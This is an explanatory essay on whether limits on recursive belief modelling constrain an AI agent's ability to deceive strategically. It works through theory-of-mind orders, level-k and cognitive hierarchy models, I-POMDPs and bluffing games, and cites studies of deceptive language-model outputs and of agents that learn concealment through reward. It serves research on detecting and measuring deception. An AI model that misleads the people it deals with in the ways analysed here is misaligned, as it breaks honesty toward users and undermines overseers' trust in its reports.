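# How the depth of recursive belief modelling bounds an AI agent's capacity for strategic deception

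## Beliefs about beliefs, and what counts as deception

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others, and to use them to predict or influence behaviour. People apply it recursively, thinking about what others think, including what others think about them. Psychologists, game theorists and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to establish how many layers of this an agent can handle. This matters for deception because an agent that deliberately misleads someone has to track what that person believes. A limit on the number of layers an AI agent can handle may therefore limit how well it can deceive, and testing its belief modelling might give some warning before any deception occurs.

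Whether that inference holds depends on several terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A used-car sale can introduce them. The seller knows that the gearbox is failing, but the buyer does not, and she may or may not be suspicious.

### Orders of belief

The order of a belief is the number of belief attributions nested in it. "The seller thinks the gearbox is failing" is first-order. "The seller thinks the buyer thinks the car is sound" is second-order. "The seller thinks the buyer thinks the seller thinks the car is sound" is third-order, and means that the seller expects the buyer to believe he is being honest. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) counts orders the same way, starting with zero-order reasoning, which concerns facts about the world. Reasoning of order k + 1 models someone's reasoning of order k.

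Suspicion is a higher-order belief. A suspicious buyer need not have any view about the gearbox. She holds a second-order belief, that the seller knows something bad about the car, so she discounts whatever he tells her. A seller who anticipates this holds a third-order belief, and he might point out a scratched door and a worn tyre to seem as if he is hiding nothing.

How he acts on such beliefs depends on his payoffs. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what he expects the other side to do. Suppose a trusting buyer pays $5,000 for a car he describes as sound, a suspicious buyer takes it to a mechanic and walks away, and any buyer pays $1,500 if he admits the fault. If he thinks the buyer is suspicious with probability q, the false description earns him $5,000 × (1 − q) on average and the admission earns $1,500, so the false description is his best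 response whenever q is below 0.7. The gearbox is equally bad whatever the value of q, so only his estimate of her state of mind changes his choice.

### Lying and deceiving

The seller has private information, something relevant to the deal that the buyer does not know. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel bases his definitions on such encounters. A Sender observes the state of the world and sends a message. A Receiver sees the message but not the state, and makes a decision. Messages have accepted meanings, and a message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the state the Sender has observed. Loosely, lying is saying what one believes to be false. This definition does not depend on the listener, so the seller who says "the gearbox is fine" lies even if nobody is paying attention.

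Deception is different. It requires the Sender to have a model of how the audience interprets what he does, and Sobel says outright that this takes a theory of mind. A message is deceptive, on his account, if it leaves the Receiver further from the truth than some other message the Sender could have sent. Write θ for the true state and μ(· | m) for the beliefs that message m produces. Then m is deceptive if there is an alternative message n, one that leaves the Receiver giving θ at least some probability, such that

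μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1,

where ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the true state no probability at all. In words, m produces the beliefs that n would have produced, diluted with falsehood. Say that an admission would make the buyer certain of the fault, while "it runs perfectly" leaves her thinking a fault has a 10% chance. Her beliefs after the false assurance are then one part what the admission would have produced and nine parts certainty that the car is sound. So p is 0.1, and the assurance is deceptive.

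A statement can be a lie without deceiving anyone, or deceive without being a lie. A seller who calls every car on his lot the best in town is lying, but buyers expect this puffery and discount it, so nobody ends up with a false belief. If he says that a car passed its inspection in March, the statement may be true and still mislead badly if the gearbox began to slip in April. Messages cannot deceive a Receiver who ignores them altogether, and a lie is sure to produce a wholly inaccurate belief only when the Receiver is credulous, taking each message at its accepted meaning.

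The definition is broad. It compares what the Sender said with what the Sender could have said, so silence about the gearbox counts as deceptive if an admission would have brought the buyer closer to the truth. Sobel considered using the Receiver's prior beliefs as the benchmark but decided against it, partly because a message could then count as deceptive without having influenced anyone. He also leaves out consequences, so a doctor who hides a terminal diagnosis out of kindness is deceiving. He calls the self-serving case a bluff, which is a deceptive message or action that the Sender would not choose if the Receiver knew the truth. A large poker bet on a weak hand is a bluff, though a bluff need not involve a lie.

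Debates about AI agents mostly concern strategic deception: behaviour that an agent chooses because it expects the behaviour to give someone else a false belief that serves the agent. This is close to a bluff, but whether a message is a bluff depends on the beliefs and payoffs attached to it, while strategic deception also depends on why the agent produced it. The agent must be using what can be called planning theory of mind, a causal model of another's beliefs and desires that guides the choice of actions to change them. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, point out that research has traditionally studied prediction (a person stuck in traffic will be angry) much more than planning (how to cheer that person up), which is what deceiving the buyer requires.

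### Misleading without a model of the target

Much misleading behaviour fails the "because" test. Three car salesmen can all leave their customers with false beliefs without choosing their words to create those beliefs. The first misreads the mechanic's report and passes on the mistake. The second, new to the job, recites a misleading script from his employer. The third noticed years ago that cars sell faster when he says "one careful owner", and has said it ever since without wondering what it leads buyers to believe.

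Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes similar distinctions for language models. He imagines a program that prints "I will (or will not) trade on insider information. I will (or will not) admit this to the user", choosing each option by coin flip. A quarter of the time it prints that it will make the trade and will not admit it, though nothing in the program selected that output for its effect on the reader. Language models usually produce text by sampling from a set of probabilities, so a model that gives the true answer the highest probability will still sometimes print a false one by chance.

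To distinguish deception from unreliability, Shkolnikov compares falsehoods that benefit the system with falsehoods that don't. In a simulated stock-trading task, denying an insider trade that took place protects the gains, but confessing to one that never happened has no such benefit. A merely unreliable system should make both errors, so a system that makes the profitable error more often is responding to the advantage of misleading.

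Even that falls short of strategic deception, because a habit can also depend on what benefits the agent. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) distinguish model-free deception, which an agent learns by trial and error, from model-based deception, which targets another agent's inferences. They classify the ruses of the Go program AlphaGo as model-free, along with the strategic hiding of information by Cicero, Meta's system for the board game Diplomacy.

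Changing what the target knows can help distinguish belief modelling from habit. Once the buyer has read the mechanic's report, "it runs perfectly" can no longer fool her. A seller who is modelling her beliefs drops the line, while one acting on habit repeats it. Shkolnikov experimented on two families of openly downloadable models and found some deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism that would explain it. The experiments also found direct evidence that what the recipient knows can change a model's preference for a deceptive answer. Such a change is better evidence of belief modelling than a false statement alone, but it is not proof, since enough training could produce a habit that responds to cues about what the target has seen.

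### Available and used depth

Available depth is the greatest number of nested layers of belief an agent can handle. Used depth is the number it applies on a given occasion, which depends partly on what it expects of the other side. A seller capable of third-order reasoning does not need it when the buyer is already about to pay. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) treats deciding whether to use theory of mind, and how deeply, as a separate step that comes before any inference about beliefs.

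Both simulated agents and people may reason at a shallower depth than they are capable of. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) built agents that make a separate prediction at each order available to them and keep a running confidence in each. A second-order agent may play like a first-order one if its first-order predictions keep coming true and its second-order ones do not. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge found that human players of the Mod game, which resembles rock-paper-scissors but has many more moves, adjust their level to that of their computer opponent. Observed depth is therefore at best a lower bound on available depth, since a player may reason shallowly only because its opponent does.

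### Four ways of counting

Nested questions are one of several scales for the depth of belief modelling. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes level-k models, in which a level-0 player follows a fixed, non-strategic behaviour (the anchor) and a player at each higher level best-responds to the level below. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses depth of mentalising (DoM), which starts at −1 for an agent that models nobody.

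The theory-of-mind (ToM) orders of de Weerd and colleagues are easiest to see in repeated rock-paper-scissors. A ToM0 agent remembers that his opponent mostly played paper, expects paper again, and plays scissors. A ToM1 agent remembers that he himself mostly played paper, expects his opponent to answer with scissors, and plays rock. A ToM2 agent remembers that his opponent mostly played paper, reasons that she expects scissors from him and will therefore play rock, and plays paper.

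| What the seller acts on | Order of belief, counting his own | Level-k | Depth of mentalising | de Weerd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No view of the buyer at all | 0 | Level-0 | DoM(−1) | No counterpart |
| "She will pay the asking price" | 1 | Level-1 | DoM(0) | ToM0 |
| "She thinks the car is sound" | 2 | Level-2 | DoM(1) | ToM1 |
| "She thinks I think the car is sound" | 3 | Level-3 | DoM(2) | ToM2 |

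The entries in each row match only approximately, and least well at the bottom. The modeller stipulates what a level-0 player does, whereas a DoM(−1) agent pursues its own rewards. A ToM0 agent extrapolates from past moves and cannot represent an opponent whose goals differ from its own, while a DoM(0) agent infers what the other side wants. Two agents in the same row can therefore choose different actions in the same game.

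Answering a nested question takes one more order of theory of mind than the character in the story needs, because the person answering stands outside the story. A seller needs only ToM1 to have a belief about what the buyer thinks of the car. Someone answering the second-order question "What does the seller think the buyer thinks about the car?" needs ToM2, because they have to represent the seller's belief about the buyer's belief.

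A question's wording can also exaggerate its depth. Suppose the seller and buyer watch together as a mechanic finds the fault. If we then ask what the seller thinks the buyer thinks the seller thinks, that single event settles every layer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a question's effective order as the number of distinct events needed to settle its successive layers. In this example, the named order is three and the effective order is one.

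Labels also differ between papers. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a "ToM-0" agent treats its partner as part of the environment, which puts it in the top row of the table, one step below the ToM0 of de Weerd and colleagues. The "Level 0" agent in *Humans depart from optimal computational models of interactive decision-making during competition* also has no model of the other player. But in *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, a level 0 agent models its partner as a "level −1" agent that does not learn, in line with the DoM scale. Comparing depth figures from two papers therefore requires checking what the lowest agent does in each.

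### Three claims about depth

"Depth limits deception" can mean at least three things, and any of them could be true while another is false.

The minimum-depth claim is that an agent cannot deceive strategically below some order of belief. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the usual reason: to induce a false belief on purpose, an agent must understand that others can hold false beliefs. They trace the link to the psychologists Wimmer and Perner, who observed in 1983 that the victim's mistaken belief is a sub-goal of the deceiver's plan. Much of this follows from the definition of strategic deception, which makes the claim safe but limits its use. The salesman who says "one careful owner" out of habit falls below any such minimum, but his customers lose just as much money.

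The relative-advantage claim is that an agent can exploit a target that models beliefs less deeply than it does. Alon, Barnby and colleagues write that agents with low depth of mentalising are "doomed to be manipulated" by those with more. Zhang and Sarkar give the same asymmetry as a reason to measure strategic depth in language models, since the people who deal with these models have limited depth themselves. If the claim is right, measuring an AI agent's depth is of little use without also measuring the depth of whoever it is dealing with.

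Continued scaling, the most ambitious of the three, holds that deception keeps improving with each added layer, so measuring depth would also measure deceptive capacity. Simulations by de Weerd and colleagues give an early reason to doubt this. Across four competitive games, first- and second-order agents clearly beat opponents one order below them, third-order agents barely did, and a fourth order helped only in special circumstances. These games used hand signs and numbered tokens, and the players told each other nothing, so the results bear on deception only indirectly.

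## How formal models define depth of belief modelling

How many layers of belief modelling a player uses depends partly on what she expects of the other players. Game theorists and AI researchers have built formal models of these expectations, and "depth" means something slightly different in each.

### Level-k and the guessing game

In a well-known guessing game, each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If level-0 players pick at random, their guesses average 50, which is the anchor. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level-0, so she guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3, and guesses 22.2. In general a level-k player guesses

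50 × (2/3)^k,

which is 14.8 at level 3 and 9.9 at level 4, and approaches 0 without reaching it.

Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only equilibrium, the one set of guesses at which every player is best-responding to the others' actual guesses. Players can also reach it by reasoning without an anchor. The average cannot exceed 100, so nobody should guess above 66.7. If everyone sees that, nobody should guess above 44.4, and so on down to 0. Getting all the way to 0 requires every player to be rational, to believe that the others are rational, to believe that the others believe it, and so on without end. A level-k player instead starts from the anchor and takes only k best-response steps, and that number is her depth in this model.

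Vincent Crawford (2009), in *Master Class on Structural Nonequilibrium Models of Strategic Thinking*, notes that few real players seem to be level-0. Level-0 matters mainly as a description of what level-1 players expect from others. Players at level 1 and above understand the game and respond rationally to their beliefs, but their beliefs about other players are too simple.

The belief that every other player is exactly one level lower gets less plausible as k rises. A level-10 player is certain that all the other players are level 9, so she guesses 0.9.

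### Cognitive hierarchy

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player believe in a mixture of all the levels below her own. They assume that levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution, so that the share of players at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average level. Under this formula the ratio of level-k players to level-(k − 1) players is τ/k, which falls as k rises. Their reason for wanting this is that each further step takes more working memory, so fewer and fewer people should go on to the next one.

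A level-k player knows the relative numbers of players below her, but she overlooks anyone at her own level or above. She therefore rescales the shares of the lower levels so that they add up to one. Her belief that another player is at level h is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)], for h below k.

If the average level is 1.5, about 22.3% of players are at level 0 and 33.5% at level 1. A level-2 player considers only these two groups, so she rescales their shares to weights of 0.4 and 0.6. She expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses 26.7. A level-3 player puts weights of roughly 0.28, 0.41 and 0.31 on levels 0, 1 and 2, expects an average of 35.9, and guesses 23.9.

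| Level | Guess under level-k | Guess under cognitive hierarchy, average level 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |
| Limit | 0 | 22.3 |

The guesses in the right-hand column settle down because the beliefs do. Players at levels 9 and 10 have almost the same picture of the population, so they make almost the same guess. Camerer and colleagues point out that at high levels a player therefore gains nothing from thinking one step further. (Groups of people new to the game usually average between 20 and 35, well short of equilibrium.)

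Extra steps of reasoning can make a player's guess worse. In a large population that fits the right-hand column, the average guess is about 33.5 and the winning number is about 22.3. A newcomer who reasons by level-k and stops at level 2 guesses 22.2, which is almost exactly right. If she continues to level 5, she guesses 6.6 and loses badly, because each extra step makes her beliefs about the other players less accurate. This counts against the claim that strategic performance keeps improving with depth. Whether an extra layer helps depends on how well the player has judged the other players' depth.

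A player can revise that judgement as she plays. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple rule, in which the estimated average level is (a + the sum of the levels observed) / (b + the number of rounds observed). The constants a and b express the player's starting opinion. With a = 3 and b = 2, she starts at 1.5, and after watching an opponent play at levels 3, 3, 2 and 2, she moves to 13/6, or about 2.2.

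The rule requires her to tell an opponent's level from his moves, which is impossible in some games. If only two people play the guessing game, the lower number always wins, so everyone from level 1 upwards should choose 0. A choice of 0 then shows that a player has probably taken at least one step, but not how many more she could take.

### Interactive POMDPs

The guessing game ends after one move, but deception often takes longer. The deceiver then has to track how the target's beliefs change as she observes more. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, developed the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) for such encounters.

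An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes a single agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states and revises them after each action and observation. It chooses actions based on the rewards it expects now and later. In the standard example, Ann faces two doors. One hides a tiger, and she loses 100 points if she opens it. The other hides a prize worth 10 points. She can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which she hears from the tiger's side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is worth the risk only if she is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. If she starts out thinking the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, one growl makes her 85% sure of its location, and two from the same side make her 97% sure.

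Now Ben faces the same two doors. Whenever Ann or Ben opens one, the tiger's location is randomized again, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Ann can hear doors creak, but not reliably. She wants to know whether Ben is about to open a door, which depends on where he thinks the tiger is.

Ann is now uncertain about the **interactive state**, a pair (s, m) in which s is the tiger's location and m is a model of Ben. The model can be crude, such as one in which Ben picks his actions at random. It can also be what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call an intentional model, which gives Ben his own beliefs, preferences and senses and assumes that he acts rationally on them.

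**The belief update.** Write a_A and a_B for Ann's and Ben's actions and o for what Ann hears. Her new belief in the pair (s′, m′) is proportional to the sum, over all earlier pairs (s, m) and all actions Ben might have taken, of

b(s, m) × Pr(a_B | m) × Pr(s′ | s, a_A, a_B) × Pr(o | s′, a_A, a_B) × Pr(m′ | m, s′, a_A, a_B).

The first factor is Ann's old belief. The others are the probabilities that Ben would act that way, that the tiger would end up at s′, that Ann would then hear what she heard, and that Ben's observations would have changed his beliefs in the way m′ describes.

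Suppose Ann knows that Ben, like her, starts out with no idea where the tiger is. She listens. She works through Ben's decision and concludes that he is listening too. He will hear a growl and become 85% confident of one side, but she cannot tell which. She then hears a growl from the left and no creak. She is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left and 74.5% sure that Ben thinks so too (0.85 × 0.85 for the case where both heard correctly, plus 0.15 × 0.15 for the case where both misheard).

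**Nested planning.** To know how likely Ben is to take each action, Ann has to solve his decision problem. If Ben has a model of Ann, his problem contains a version of hers, which may contain another version of his. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this regress by building models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as random noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent can consider models of levels 0 and 1, and so on, so no agent has a model of a partner at its own level or above. Depth is the number of decision-makers nested inside one another. The bottom level corresponds roughly to the DoM(−1) agent of Alon and colleagues. However, their agent is typically short-sighted and reactive, while a level-0 agent in an I-POMDP plans ahead.

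In the tiger game, a level-0 Ann assumes that Ben acts at random with fixed probabilities, listening 80% of the time and opening each door 10% of the time. A level-1 Ann tracks Ben's beliefs and so predicts his actions better. In one three-move game, she starts with no information about his beliefs, but after listening once and hearing a growl and no creak, she can predict with 96.6% confidence that he will listen on his next move. The benefit depends on the length of the game. With one move to play, a level-1 Ann expects to do no better than a level-0 Ann. With two, she expects to do slightly better, but only because she knows how many moves Ben has left. Tracking his beliefs starts to improve her expected result when there are three moves to play.

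Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that no agent can alter another's beliefs directly. Ann can change Ben's beliefs only through something he observes, such as the creak of a door she opens. Deceivers work under the same restriction, so they have to plan what evidence the target will see and predict how the target will interpret it.

### What nesting costs

Suppose an agent considers M candidate models at each level. At level 1 it has to solve M level-0 problems to predict its partner. At level 2 it has to solve M level-1 problems, each containing M level-0 problems, for a total of M² level-0 problems. An agent at level l therefore faces on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten candidates per level, that is about a thousand problems at level 3 and a million at level 6. Even a single POMDP can be very hard to solve. With a finite number of moves the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no known method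 solves every case in a reasonable time, and with an infinite number of moves no algorithm can solve every case.

Level-k reasoning takes much less computation because it has only one candidate at each level. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a level-k player in a sequential game solves a number of ordinary decision problems proportional to k, and only needs to do so once. Some of the difficulty returns when opponents can be at different levels, because the player has to plan without knowing which kind he is facing. To avoid the full calculation, Zhu and colleagues use an approximation in which the player evaluates each action against each lower level separately, then averages the results, weighted by his beliefs. He has to redo this whenever those beliefs change.

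The exponential formula therefore describes a trade-off between how deeply an agent reasons and how many possibilities it keeps open, rather than a fixed limit on depth. An agent that can solve about a thousand problems can consider 32 candidates per level at depth 2, 4 at depth 5, or 2 at depth 10. An agent that knows its target well has fewer candidates to consider, so it can reason more deeply than an agent dealing with a stranger.

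In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) approximate the beliefs at each level with a set of random samples. This makes nested beliefs easier to track, but it does not reduce the number of possible plans the agent has to compare.

### Infinite hierarchies

Traditional game theory sets no limit on depth. It often assumes that the rules of a game and the rationality of the players are common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on forever. Mutual knowledge is much weaker, since it requires only that each person knows the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. They have mutual knowledge of this even if none of them thinks the others know it.

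An infinite stack of beliefs sounds impossible to write down, but the economist John Harsanyi found a compact way to do it. As Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, explains, the trick is to describe each player by a "type", which comes with probabilities about the other players' types. Say that a used-car seller either knows of a fault or thinks the car is sound, and that a buyer is either trusting or suspicious. Four short entries are enough:

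- A seller who knows of the fault thinks the buyer is trusting with probability 0.7.
- A seller who thinks the car is sound puts this at 0.9.
- A trusting buyer thinks the seller knows of a fault with probability 0.1.
- A suspicious buyer puts this at 0.6.

A seller who knows of the fault therefore thinks there is a 70% chance that the buyer gives a known fault a probability of 0.1, and a 30% chance that she gives it 0.6. The sellers' entries then give the next layer, which is what each kind of buyer thinks the seller expects of her. The same four entries generate every later layer. The model may also need to specify what players would believe after a surprise, such as the buyer finding oil under the car. *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (2023) describes an extension by Battigalli and Siniscalchi in which each type also specifies these conditional beliefs.

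A player's type doesn't describe the player's capacity to reason. The four entries determine what the seller believes at the hundredth layer, whether or not any real seller could work it out. I-POMDPs use the same notion of a type, but their agents have to do the calculations. An agent with infinitely nested beliefs can in general only approach the right answer, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the hierarchy to a finite level.

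### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a large finite depth can be a very poor approximation to an infinite one. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, gives a version in which two generals must decide separately whether to attack. The enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong. If both generals attack a weak enemy, each gains 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses 2. A general who does not attack gets 0. Attacking a weak enemy is therefore worthwhile only if the other general's chance of attacking is above two-thirds.

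Only the first general learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, his computer automatically emails the second general's computer, and each computer automatically confirms every message it receives until one gets lost. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 10%. Every message that arrives adds a layer of knowledge. After the first, the second general knows that the enemy is weak; after the second, the first general knows that she knows; and after the third, she knows that he knows that she knows.

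If it were common knowledge that the enemy was weak, the generals could attack together, each rightly expecting the other to do the same. With emails they never can, if both reason without limit:

1. The second general stays put if she has received nothing, because the enemy is then probably strong.
2. Suppose the first general's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either that message got lost or the reply did. The first is slightly more likely (52.6%), since a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. So the second general has probably received nothing and will stay put, and he should too.
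3. Suppose the second general has received one message and heard nothing after her confirmation. By the same reasoning, the confirmation probably got lost, which leaves the first general in the position just described. He will stay put, so she should as well.

The same argument applies at every step, so the generals still do not attack after a million messages, even though they have many levels of shared knowledge.

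Strzalecki shows that generals in the email game can coordinate an attack if their reasoning is limited. The game has two kinds of depth: the layers of knowledge created by the messages and the steps of reasoning each general can carry out. Suppose level-0 generals always attack. In the level-k model, a first general at level k attacks once his computer has sent more than k/2 messages, so at level 10 he waits for six. The required number of messages rises with k, and in the limit nobody attacks.

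The cognitive hierarchy gives a different result. With an average level of 1.5 again, suppose the first general is level-2 and his computer has sent one message. He believes there is a 0.4 probability that his partner is level-0 and will certainly attack, and a 0.6 probability that his partner is level-1 and will attack only if the message arrived, which has a probability of 47.4%. The chance that his partner attacks is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.474, or 68.4%, just above the two-thirds he needs. Repeating the calculation for higher levels shows that two messages from his computer are enough for the first general to attack at any level, because he expects his partner to reason less deeply than he does.

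Strzalecki also adds players with no limit on their reasoning. They too can attack after enough messages, provided they believe that fewer than a third of the others are also unlimited. He concludes that behaviour depends mostly on players' beliefs about other people's depth. Raising a player's own limit doesn't change his behaviour if those beliefs stay the same, but changing the beliefs can, even if his limit stays fixed. Measuring only how deeply these players can reason would therefore not have predicted what they do.

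### How much rests on the anchor

Whether the generals attack also depends on how level-0 generals behave. If level-0 generals never attack, nobody at any level does. Cognitive hierarchy models usually assume that level-0 players choose at random between the available actions, which here means attacking half the time. A level-1 general then sees only a 50% chance of support and doesn't attack, and neither does anyone at a higher level. Strzalecki finds that his results hold when level-0 generals attack with a probability above two-thirds.

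Estimates of a player's depth also depend on the anchor. In the guessing game, a guess of 33.3 indicates level 1 if the anchor is 50. If level-0 players are drawn to high numbers and average 75, level-1 players guess 50 and level-2 players guess 33.3, so the same guess indicates level 2. Crawford calls the specification of level 0 "the main issue in defining a level-k model" and thinks it has to suit the setting. Random choice may be reasonable for picking numbers, but where people send each other messages, he suggests players start from what the messages literally mean.

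His example comes from the Chinese historical novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Cao Cao is fleeing and can take either an easy main road or the rough Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lies in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao decides the fires must be a trick to scare him off, takes the Huarong Road, and is caught.

Suppose a level-0 pursuer lights fires where he really is, and a level-0 fugitive avoids them. A level-1 pursuer expects this, so he lights fires on one road and waits on the other. A level-2 fugitive expects that trick and heads for the fires. A level-3 pursuer therefore waits beside them. Under these level-0 assumptions, Cao Cao acts like a level-2 player and Kongming like a level-3 player, although Kongming's fires mark his real position, just as a level-0 pursuer's would.

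With a random anchor, a level-0 pursuer's fires reveal nothing about where he is, so a level-1 fugitive has no reason to pay attention to them. A level-2 pursuer then has no reason to care where he lights them. If indifferent players choose at random, the fires remain meaningless at every level, and Kongming can't use them to deceive anyone, however deep his reasoning.

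## How much depth each kind of deception needs

Kongming's campfires fool Cao Cao only because Cao Cao has a theory about Kongming's intentions. Much deception needs far less belief modelling. A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes misleads birds without any idea of what they think. Testing the minimum-depth claim therefore requires asking, for each kind of deception, which belief the deceiver must represent and whether a learned rule could work instead.

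### Concealment that reward alone can produce

Software agents can learn to hide what they are if hiding improves their score. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents by trial and error on a game with three teams. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to safety, a red soldier tries to find and kill him, and a green lumberjack earns points for cutting wood. Only red can see which team the others belong to. The green agent got no bonus for misleading anyone, yet it gradually learned to disguise its team. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pass for green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green. An agent can learn to avoid that hostility through trial and error, without representing anyone's beliefs.

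Red did not learn to deceive from the game's own rewards. Aitchison and colleagues therefore gave some red agents a bonus of −log ρ for each action, where

ρ = (probability that a red player would act this way) / (average probability across all teams).

The average gives each team the weight that red thinks the observer gives it. If a red player would shoot in some direction 60% of the time and the average is 20%, then ρ is 3 and the agent gets a penalty of log 3 for shooting. Walking up to a tree might have a ρ of 1/4, which gives a bonus of log 4. The bonus relies on second-order modelling because the agent has to predict how each observer will interpret its actions.

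The bonus made blue's beliefs less accurate. Against these red agents, blue soldiers gave players' true teams an average probability of 0.617, below the 0.659 they would have reached just by knowing how many players each team had. Against ordinary red agents, the average was 0.707. Red's average score rose only from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where −10 is a defeat, so red still lost most of the time.

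The part of the network that made the second-order predictions served only to calculate the bonus, and the agents could play without it once training was over. Someone, or something, had to model beliefs to create the habit, but the finished agent did not need that model to use it. (The part that chose the actions may have learned some belief modelling of its own. The experiment does not settle this.)

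### From a plain lie to a double bluff

A used-car seller who lies on purpose, saying "it runs perfectly", needs only a second-order belief if the buyer takes his word. If the buyer is suspicious, the seller needs a third-order belief, as when he points out a scratched door to seem honest. Either ploy can also be a habit he picked up because it sells cars faster.

In a double bluff, the deceiver tells the truth and expects the listener to reject it. Suppose a car salesman wants to keep the best car on the lot for his cousin. He praises it to a buyer, and she assumes he is trying to get rid of it and picks another. He thinks that she thinks that he thinks that she will think the praise is sincere, which makes four layers of belief.

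Even a double bluff might need only a rule. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, quotes the passage of *Three Kingdoms* in which the generals explain themselves. Kongming mentions the tactic of "letting weak points look weak and strong points look strong", while Cao Cao cites military texts that say "a show of force is best where you are weak". Both men are reciting maxims, and a general could follow either one without knowing why it works. Trial and error could also produce double bluffs, since a sender who switches to the truth whenever his last lie failed will end up double-bluffing suspicious people.

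| Kind of deception | What the deceiver must represent to do it on purpose | Order of belief | A rule that could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment or mimicry shaped by reward | Nothing about beliefs | None needed | It is already a rule |
| Lie to a credulous target | "She will think it is true" | 2 | "Say it runs perfectly" |
| Lie that must survive suspicion | "She will think I think it is true" | 3 | "Admit a small fault first" |
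| Double bluff | "She thinks I think she will think it is true" | 4 | "After a failed lie, tell the truth" |

The minimum-depth claim holds for the third column, but each rule in the fourth column produces the same result without nested beliefs, at least in the circumstances where the deceiver learned it. A model of the target matters most in situations the deceiver hasn't faced before, such as the first time a buyer brings her own mechanic.

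### Lying and level

A small game shows that deeper senders don't necessarily lie more, though the table might suggest they do. A sender sees which of two boxes holds a coin and says "left" or "right". The receiver then opens one box. If she finds the coin, the sender pays her $1; otherwise she pays him $1. Level-0 senders tell the truth and level-0 receivers believe what they hear. Everyone else best-responds to a player one level lower in the other role.

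1. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe him, so he lies. A level-1 receiver expects the truth, so she believes.
2. A level-2 sender faces that level-1 receiver, who still believes, so he lies too. A level-2 receiver expects a lie and opens the other box.
3. A level-3 sender expects her to open the other box, so he tells the truth. A level-3 receiver expects the level-2 sender's lie and also opens the other box.
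4. A level-4 sender again expects her to reverse his message, so he tells the truth. A level-4 receiver expects the truth and believes it.

Both players are now behaving as they did at level 0, and the cycle starts again.

| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Truth | Believes |
| 1 | Lie | Believes |
| 2 | Lie | Reverses |
| 3 | Truth | Reverses |
| 4 | Truth | Believes |
| 5 | Lie | Believes |
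| 6 | Lie | Reverses |

(The order of belief is one higher than the sender's level here, because even a level-0 receiver has a belief, namely that the message is true.)

Against a believing receiver, a level-1 sender wins $1 every time. A level-3 sender loses $1 every time, because he wrongly expects suspicion and tells the truth. A level-5 sender wins $1 again, so depth beyond level 1 gains the sender nothing against this receiver. An observer who hears the sender tell the truth can't tell whether he is at level 0, 3 or 4.

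A sender who is unsure of the receiver's level can avoid overshooting by estimating only the probability q that she believes him. A lie earns him q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 dollars on average, and the truth earns 1 − 2q. He should therefore lie whenever q is above one half, regardless of whether a receiver who believes him is at level 0, 1, 4 or 5.

The cognitive hierarchy model includes this sort of caution. With an average level of 1.5, a level-3 sender thinks there is a 69% chance that the receiver is at level 0 or 1 and will believe him, and a 31% chance that the receiver is at level 2 and will assume the opposite of what he says. So he lies, whereas his counterpart in the level-k model tells the truth. All higher-level senders lie too, since levels 0 and 1 make up a narrow majority of the whole population, about 56%. If the average level were 2, their share would be only 41%, and senders from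 level 4 upwards would tell the truth.

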